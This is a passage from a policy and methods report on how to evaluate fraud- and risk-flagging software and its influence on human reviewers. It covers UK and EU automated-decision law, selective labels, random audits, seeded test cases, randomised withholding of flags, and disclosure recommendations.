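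### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

British law now takes a more permissive approach. The SCHUFA judgment came after Britain had left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

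Under the new rules, an organisation may make most significant decisions automatically, but it must inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter restrictions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

On the face of it, the test counts an employee as meaningfully involved in refusing a DWP advance if they consider all the relevant information, even without seeing the model's score. But nobody is involved when DWP automatically pays an advance that no fraud control has flagged. The decisions most likely to count as automated are therefore the ones in the claimant's favour, which claimants have no reason to contest. The test does not cover the choice of which requests an employee examines, unless that choice is itself a significant decision. Under the Commission's draft, the same choice counts as material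 influence.

### For and against a narrow exemption

The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The evidence on flags supports this caution, since choosing which cases to review can by itself change who is sanctioned, and reviewers' accounts of how flags affect them are unreliable. If a provider could get an exemption just by promising that a person decides, nearly every flag-only system would qualify.

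However, a narrow exemption may discourage useful checks on people. If Amsterdam wanted software to identify which caseworkers were responsible for the bias its own test had revealed, the software would have to evaluate individual staff. That would probably be profiling, so a tool meant to protect claimants would carry much the same duties as one that scores them. A city with a small budget might decide not to build it, and the bias would continue unnoticed.

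Uncertainty about the rules adds to the cost. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 110 European businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, largely because guidance and technical standards were missing. Businesses have an interest in delay, but they were right about the standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

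The burden is limited, because high-risk systems remain legal and a check that compares decisions without rating officials can still qualify for the exemption. The Commission could reduce it further by clarifying in the final guidelines whether software may show differences between individual officials if the office uses that information only to correct decisions. Under the current draft, a cautious provider would probably leave out the officials' names, which would make a biased official harder to find.

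### Intended purpose and actual use

Under the AI Act, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to the European Commission, excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service makes no difference if the provider's examples and marketing promote that use. But even an honest description covers only what the provider intends. A flag's influence depends on what reviewers do with it, which can vary with their workload, their training and whom their employer blames for mistakes.

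Two schools could buy the same exempt software for checking marks. At one, a colleague re-marks each flagged essay, while at the other, an overworked head teacher changes each flagged mark to whatever similar essays usually received. The software's intended purpose is the same at both schools, but at the second it effectively sets marks. A school that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's legal duties, but someone would first have to notice what the head teacher was doing.

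Authorities can apply a test based on purpose before a system has affected anyone. The SCHUFA test depends on how lenders use a score, so it comes closer to measuring influence but is harder to apply in advance. Under the AI Act, authorities can later re-examine a system that its provider declared exempt, order corrections, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

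An experiment that hides flags from randomly chosen reviewers could show how much the flags change their decisions, but the Commission does not ask for one. Under the draft, a provider can claim the exemption without measuring the system's effect on decisions. It has to describe the system's purpose, explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, name the condition it meets and explain why it does not profile anyone.

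## How to test a flagging system and its effect on reviewers

A test of a flagging system has to measure both how well the detector finds bad cases and how flagging affects the whole review process. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other. The arrows in the helmet-display experiment were always right, yet they seem to have made people miss the most important target more often. The risk score in Colorado was only moderately accurate. Grimon and Mills report that it rated a child who was later placed in foster care as riskier than one who wasn't about 76% of the time. Yet children whose social workers could see the score had fewer injuries.

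### Sensitivity at a fixed review capacity

When staff cannot examine every flag, sensitivity at a fixed review capacity is more useful than the overall sensitivity that operators often report. To calculate it, the operator ranks all claims by score, takes as many from the top as staff can review, and works out what share of all frauds is among them. The invented screening system has an overall sensitivity of 80%, but if staff can review only 2,000 of its 5,750 flags and choose them at random, they will see about 278 of the 1,000 frauds. If they instead review the 2,000 highest-scoring claims, and these contain 500 frauds, sensitivity at that capacity is 50%. Another detector that flags only 700 frauds in total, but places 600 of them in its top 2,000, would be better for this office.

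Overall accuracy remains a poor guide, because software that never flagged anything would score higher than the invented system. Counting cases also treats a small fraud like a large one. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) tested rules for approving payments without review. In one set of European card payments, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the number of payments approved. An operator that cares about losses should therefore also report the share of fraudulent money that its reviewers see.

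### The truth about unchecked cases

All these measures require knowing which cases are truly bad, but operators usually learn that only for cases someone chose to check. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. If an officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but if the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

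An example in *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how large the resulting error can be. Scaled to 100,000 cases, the example has 82,000 harmless cases and 18,000 bad ones. People learn the outcome of 95% of the harmless cases but only 4% of the bad ones, so they see 77,900 harmless cases and 720 bad ones. Bad cases therefore appear to make up 0.9% of the total instead of 18%.

Medical researchers call their version of the problem verification bias. Patients have a biopsy only if their scan looks suspicious, so doctors rarely discover the cancers that the scan missed. The same bias would make the invented screening system look more sensitive than it is. Suppose that staff check every flagged claim and a random 1% of the unflagged ones. They will find 800 frauds among the flagged claims and about 2 in the unflagged sample, for an apparent sensitivity of 800 out of 802, or 99.8%. Counting each fraud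 from the 1% sample as 100 frauds brings the estimate back to 80%, but only if staff picked the unflagged claims at random. If they picked the ones that looked odd, nobody knows how many frauds to count for each one they found.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one releases 80%. The researcher takes the defendants whom the lenient judge released and counts those the model rates riskiest as detained, until only 80% of that judge's original defendants remain free. The outcomes of all those still free are known, so the researcher can compare their failure rate with that of the defendants the strict judge released. The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar cases. The method also can't evaluate how a flagging system handles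 unflagged claims that no reviewer sees, because there are no decisions to compare.

### Retraining on the detector's own choices

Selective labels become more harmful when an operator uses them to train the next version of the detector, as DWP does with the results of its reviews. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 frauds in the screening example involve stolen identities and the other 500 involve invented rents. The detector flags 480 of the identity frauds and 320 of the rent frauds. If the operator trains a new model and treats every unflagged claim as honest, 20 identity frauds and 180 rent frauds will be labelled honest in the training data. The new model will probably flag fewer claims with signs of an invented rent, because many of the claims with those signs in its training data were labelled honest.

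Reviewers will then find even fewer rent frauds, and the operator will take this as evidence that the model is right not to flag them. Meanwhile, precision may stay the same or even rise. Leaving unflagged claims out of the training data avoids labeling missed frauds as honest, but the new model still learns nothing about the frauds that the old one missed. If flags also sway reviewers, some labels on flagged claims will be wrong too. To break the loop, the operator needs labels for cases that the detector did not choose.

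### Random audits of unflagged cases

The most direct way to get such labels is to check a random sample of unflagged cases. In the invented system, 200 frauds remain among 94,250 unflagged claims, a rate of about 0.21%. A random audit of 1,000 of these claims would find about two frauds.

Finding none would be only mildly reassuring. If p is the true rate of fraud among unflagged claims, the chance that 1,000 random checks find nothing is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when

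p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

An audit that finds no fraud is still compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, or about 280 missed frauds. Even with the true number, 200, the audit has a 12% chance of finding none.

Finding exactly two frauds would leave even more uncertainty. The 95% range would run from about 20 missed frauds to about 680, which means a sensitivity between 54% and 97%. An audit of 10,000 claims that found 21 frauds would narrow the sensitivity range to between 73% and 87%. At ten minutes per claim, that audit would take one person about a year.

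An operator can learn more from the same effort by auditing some groups more heavily, such as claims that scored just below the threshold. If staff check 10% of those and 1% of the rest, each fraud they find counts as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second. Every claim must still have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

A small audit may not even show which kind of error matters more. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a similar problem in research data labelled by an AI model, and warns that the common practice of checking only flagged records overlooks those the model missed. In one of its tests, a pilot audit of 400 records contained only four misses, too few to show where further checks should go, but a pilot of 1,500 records was enough.

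### The US tax authority's research audits

The IRS has audited randomly selected returns for research since 2001, under its National Research Program. The first round covered about 46,000 returns and oversampled people with high incomes, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. The traditional method sorts returns into groups by characteristics such as income and self-employment, then picks at random within each group. Elzayn and colleagues used these audits to simulate different rules for choosing taxpayers and to trace the racial disparity to the choice of target.

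The programme has since shrunk, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS examined about 4,000 research returns for 2017, and has used AI models to help choose the sample since its 2019 pilot. It selected 4,000 returns for 2021, but only 1,500 came from a sample in which every return had a chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because its models predicted that an audit would change the tax bill by a large amount.

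Those 2,500 audits may recover more money, but they show little about what the models overlook. The program used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the EITC, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500 a year. Future studies of how the IRS treats these claimants will have much less evidence. GAO also found that the IRS had dropped the traditional method without a plan for evaluating the new one.

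Examiners miss some violations even in random audits. The IRS adjusts its research data for these undetected violations, and GAO reports that the adjustment nearly doubles the estimate. An audit of unflagged benefit claims would also miss frauds that leave no trace in the file, so the 0.3% limit applies only to frauds that the auditors could recognise.

### Seeded cases

When bad cases are too rare for random audits, operators can plant some. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was artificial. If the screener misses it, the software records the miss and usually notifies the screener. The airport can use these records to measure how often its staff recognise weapons.

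A planted case tests different things depending on where it enters the process and whether it carries a flag. A fake fraudulent claim that enters before the detector tests the whole process. One that goes straight to a reviewer with a flag tests whether the reviewer recognises a true alarm, and one that arrives without a flag tests whether the reviewer becomes less careful when the software raises no flag. The test also needs harmless cases with false flags, because without them a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

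Planting test cases can change the vigilance it is meant to measure. Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a real weapon and the software adds an artificial one to every fiftieth bag. Screeners will then see about 200 artificial weapons for each real one. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so screeners may become more alert, which is a benefit while the programme continues. But the measured detection rate is then the rate for screeners who expect regular tests, and it could fall if the tests stopped. Screeners may also learn to recognise the stored pictures instead of weapons in general.

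Planted cases also cover only the threats their designers thought of. They can show that reviewers miss a known kind of fraud, but finding a new kind requires checks on real cases.

### Designs for measuring the effect of flags

Audits and planted cases show what the review process catches. Measuring how flags change that process requires comparing cases or teams that have flags with ones that do not.

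| Design | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Run the detector silently | Detector's performance on live cases, and decisions without flags | Any effect of flags |
| Withhold some flags at random | Total effect of a flag | The split between selection and judgement, unless reviewers also see some flagged cases with the flag hidden |
| Compare cases on either side of the threshold | Total effect near the threshold | Effect on cases with much higher scores |
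| Record a judgement before showing the flag | Judgement effect | Selection effect |
| Give the system to some teams and not others, at random | Effect on all cases, including unflagged ones | Small effects, unless there are many teams |

### Running the detector silently

In a silent trial, the detector scores live cases, but the people handling them don't see the results. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British example, in which radiologists couldn't see the software's findings and the findings didn't affect patients' care. A silent trial can reveal problems that tests on old data can miss, such as missing records or slow responses. It also avoids one source of bias, because the flags can't sway reviewers when they decide which cases are bad.

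Silent running does not solve the problem of selective labels. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in ultrasound images. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, which depended partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. A model could therefore seem inaccurate because its results differed from surgeons' decisions, even if the surgeons were wrong.

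A silent trial also cannot measure the effect of flags, because reviewers do not see them. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial cannot directly show whether software reduces pathologists' workload. It can still provide a baseline by recording how often reviewers examine and penalise the cases that would have been flagged. Comparing results before and after the flags become visible is risky, because caseloads and staffing also change. A better design is to switch the system on for randomly chosen teams at different times, as the Chilean insurer did with its clinics.

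A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found wide variation in how researchers describe silent trials and no formal guidance on running them in healthcare.

### Withholding a random share of flags

The strongest way to test a single system is to have the detector score every case, then withhold some of its flags at random. The cases with shown flags and those with withheld flags should then be equally suspicious, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance comes from the flags.

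A third group can separate the selection effect from the judgement effect. The operator randomly divides claims that score above the threshold into three groups, shown here with the earlier example's rates of review (90% or 10%) and of sanction after review (25% or 20%):

| Treatment of the claim | Chance of a sanction |
|---|---|
| Priority for review, flag visible | 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% |
| Same priority, flag hidden | 0.9 × 0.20 = 18% |
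| No flag and no priority | 0.1 × 0.20 = 2% |

The judgement effect is the difference between the top two rows, 4.5 percentage points, and the selection effect is the difference between the bottom two, 16 points. Hiding the flag works only if the queue also contains ordinary claims, because otherwise reviewers can tell that every claim was flagged. DWP already mixes other requests into its queue and hides the score, so it would only need to add the bottom group to measure its model's selection effect.

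In this example, the selection effect is much easier to detect than the judgement effect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting each effect at the 5% significance level, the operator would need roughly 50 claims in each of the bottom two groups for the selection effect, but about 1,250 in each of the top two for the judgement effect. A small trial that finds no judgement effect is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

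Grimon and Mills took two important precautions in their Colorado trial. First, they kept each family in the same group if someone reported it again. If they had randomized each report separately, a family reported twice would have had a 75% chance of getting the score at least once, and the comparison group would soon have disappeared. Second, social workers knew that scores were withheld at random, so they had no reason to treat a missing score as a sign of low risk. If reviewers don't know that flags are missing, they may trust those cases too much, and the trial would then measure reliance on the flags as well as the effect of losing the information.

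Withholding flags from some cases still can't separate compliance from reliance, which requires teams that have never had the system.

### Whether changed decisions are better

A flag may change many decisions without improving them. Improvement is hard to measure because the correct decision is unknown for people whom reviewers penalised. However, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed that a randomised trial can measure the change in errors even when the total number of errors is unknown.

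Suppose a judge decides 2,000 cases, half of them chosen at random to come with a recommendation. Without it, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 100 offend and 650 do not. With it, the judge releases 740, of whom 80 offend and 660 do not. Wrongful releases have fallen by 20. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of harmless people, so releasing 10 more of them means detaining about 10 fewer, even though nobody knows how many were detained in either group. The recommendation has therefore prevented about 30 errors.

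Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk assessment for about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random. The judge's decisions matched the software's recommendations in 70% of the cases where the judge had not seen them and 75.5% of those where the judge had. The recommendations evidently had some influence, but the judge's error rate did not change. The judge required cash bail equally often in both groups, in about a quarter of cases. These are interim results, and other judges may respond differently.

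The method requires knowing the true outcome for everyone who isn't sanctioned. Courts learn who missed a hearing and lenders learn who didn't repay, but a benefit fraud team doesn't find out about fraud it failed to detect. It would have to combine the trial with random audits of the claims it approved. Grimon and Mills avoided the problem by using hospital records, which covered children whether or not social workers had investigated their families.

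D'Amour adds that the two kinds of error may harm different people. A lender loses money when it approves a bad loan and harms the applicant when it refuses a good one, but only the lender's loss appears in the data. A single error rate could therefore improve because the operator made fewer mistakes that lost it money, even as it turned away more honest people.

### The ethics of withholding flags

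Objecting to a trial because it withholds flags on suspicious cases assumes that acting on a flag does more good than harm, which is often what the trial is meant to find out. For example, it isn't clear that hospitals would have helped patients more by using alerts for sudden kidney failure on everyone without testing them. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) randomised 2,208 patients and found that the alerts led to more diagnoses and treatment but did not improve kidney function. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies and found no fall in deaths, though the disease was less likely to get worse.

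False flags also hurt people. If the invented system withheld 50 flags, about 43 honest claimants would be spared a review, and at most about 7 frauds would escape review. At the average size of DWP's advances, roughly £570, those frauds would cost about £4,000. That is a small cost for measuring the selection effect of a system that screens 100,000 claims. Measuring the judgement effect costs even less, because every case keeps its priority for review.

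Many operators already leave flags unexamined. If staff can review only 2,000 of 5,750 flags, the operator could run an experiment without adding staff by choosing some of the 2,000 at random.

The objection to withholding flags is much stronger when a missed case could kill someone and the flags are known to work. Nobody should withhold an alarm about a suspected bomb, for example. In such fields, an operator can choose to always show the highest-scoring flags and randomise only the borderline ones, or hide the flag from the first reviewer and show it to a second before anyone acts. The operator should also commit in advance to stopping the trial if one group does much worse.

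Comparing cases just above and just below the threshold, as in the Wikipedia study, avoids the objection because it uses flags that the system would have shown anyway.

### Recording a judgement before the flag appears

Reviewers can also serve as their own comparison by recording a decision on each case before seeing the flag and another afterwards. Since they review every case, any change is a judgement effect. If the correct decision is known, the design also shows whether each change corrected a mistake or introduced one.

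*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in four medical studies. It reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the participants listed for the individual studies add up to 314. Clinicians diagnosed past cases, then saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% to 80% of the time. In most of the studies, the AI system was simulated.

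The researchers sort each decision by whether the first judgement, the advice and the final judgement were right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. They calculate several measures from how often each pattern occurs. Automation bias compares the odds that a clinician abandons a correct judgement for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. Self-anchoring bias compares the odds that a clinician keeps a wrong judgement despite correct advice with the odds of accepting the correction. For both, a value well above 1 indicates a problem. The influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI from the first judgement to the final one, after allowing for agreement by chance.

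| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Decisions changed after the advice | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI studies show why agreement is a bad measure of influence. Clinicians agreed with the AI about equally often in both, but the advice clearly influenced the X-ray decisions and had essentially no influence on the MRI ones. The MRI radiologists mostly agreed with the AI because they had already reached the same diagnosis. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer. The X-ray figures come from only seven people and 12 images, so they are very imprecise.

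One proposed measure, "appropriate influence", is less convincing. It was negative for X-rays (−0.22), even though the odds of an error halved after the advice. When the clinician and the AI are both right, it counts the case in the system's favor only if the clinician becomes more confident, so an expert who was already certain counts against the system. The simpler counts of changes for better and for worse are easier to interpret.

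Writing down a judgement before seeing the flag may lead reviewers to defend it, which would make the flag look less influential than it is in normal work. Reviewers may also change their minds simply because they looked twice, so some cases should get a second look without any flag.

### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

Fraudsters change their methods, and the results of checks may take months to arrive, so a test from last year may be a poor guide to how well the detector works today. Deng offers a framework for deciding whether an operator has enough recent evidence to let software approve or block payments without review. This matters for flag-only systems too, because an operator who automatically approves every unflagged case has delegated those decisions to software.

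The operator sets a limit on the share of automatically approved payments that may be fraudulent, then audits payments at random. Once the results arrive, the software calculates a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate and adds an allowance for change since the audits:

upper estimate + (possible increase per day × average age of the evidence in days) ≤ limit

If the total exceeds the limit, the payments go to people.

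In one of Deng's examples, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%, just below the limit of 2%. Assuming the rate had not changed since the audits, the software could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically. People still had to review the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones, 798 in total. But allowing for a rise of even 0.1 percentage points since the audits would have put the upper estimate above 2% and ruled out automatic approval.

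More auditing can reduce the total review work, up to a point. In the same set of online payments, people reviewed 27% of payments when the audit rate was 5%, because weak evidence left many payments in the manual queue. The workload fell to 23% at an audit rate of 10%, but rose to 38% at 30% because the audits themselves took so much time.

The method's weak point is its allowance for how fast the fraud rate can change. Deng proves that without such an assumption, no amount of past data can guarantee the current rate. In one simulation, setting the allowance at half its true size led the method to approve unsafe payments in up to 61% of trials. The study's historical data were too sparse to suggest a useful value, so someone has to choose one and justify it. Deng also tested the framework on past data with simulated audits and treated the audit results as correct, but real auditors who can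 see the score may be swayed by it.

### What a fixed reviewer leaves out

Operators sometimes simulate a system before buying it, but a simulation has to assume how reviewers will behave. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines SNAP, America's main food benefit. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to fund part of the benefit themselves. The study compares three ways of choosing what staff check before payment: a risk score for each case, AI flags that point to specific errors, or a combination of the two.

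The data come from the random checks that states already carry out on households receiving the benefit, so the simulation avoids the worst of the selective labels problem. The hypothetical AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and 80% of its flags are right. Reviewers have a fixed 80% chance of correcting each real error it flags. Without a flag, a check of one part of a case succeeds 50% of the time.

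| Chance that a reviewer corrects a flagged error | States brought below 6% with AI flags alone | With flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| 80% (main assumption) | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 100% | 21 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

The 27 include the District of Columbia. In the combined approach, a reviewer's mistake does more damage than the AI's. If the AI misses an error and flags nothing else in the case, staff may still find the error later in an ordinary check. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a correct flag, nobody searches that case again. Reducing the AI's detection rate to 60% therefore leaves 25 states below the limit, compared with 24 for the same reduction in reviewers' success rate.

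Assumptions about people also strongly affect the study's main result, that using risk scores alone typically costs seven times as much as combining them with flags. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success of ordinary checks from 50% to 80%, the ratio fell to 2.8. Giving the simulated staff perfect knowledge of which cases contained errors lowered it only to 3.0.

Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions one at a time, but in practice they may change together. At the main values, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, so the process corrects 64%. Suppose the state makes the AI more sensitive and it flags every detectable error, but the extra flags tire reviewers and their success rate falls to 60%. The process then corrects only 60% of detectable errors, a decline that the analysis cannot show if it holds reviewers' success rate at 80%.

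The simulation also assumes that a false flag wastes five minutes and does no other harm, so it can't show how many households would lose benefits because a reviewer believed a false flag. A pilot could measure that number and the correction rate by randomly withholding flags and having independent staff check the results. Chohlas-Wood likewise recommends running pilots in reviewers' normal work and measuring delays and demands for documents as well as payment errors.

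### What an operator should publish

Some operators keep figures secret because they fear helping fraudsters. That is a good reason to withhold the signs that a detector looks for, but total numbers reveal little about how to evade it. An operator should publish:

- how many cases the system scored and flagged, how many of each kind reviewers examined, and how many ended in a sanction, broken down by group where the numbers allow
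- the review capacity, and the detector's estimated sensitivity at that capacity
- its precision, with an explanation of who decided which flags were right and whether they could see the flag
- the size, date and results of the latest random audit of unflagged cases, including the range of missed cases that those results allow
- the share of planted cases that the detector flagged and that reviewers then recognised
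- the difference in outcomes between cases with a visible flag, a hidden flag and no flag, with the number of cases in each group
- how long wrongly flagged people waited, and how many sanctions were reversed on appeal
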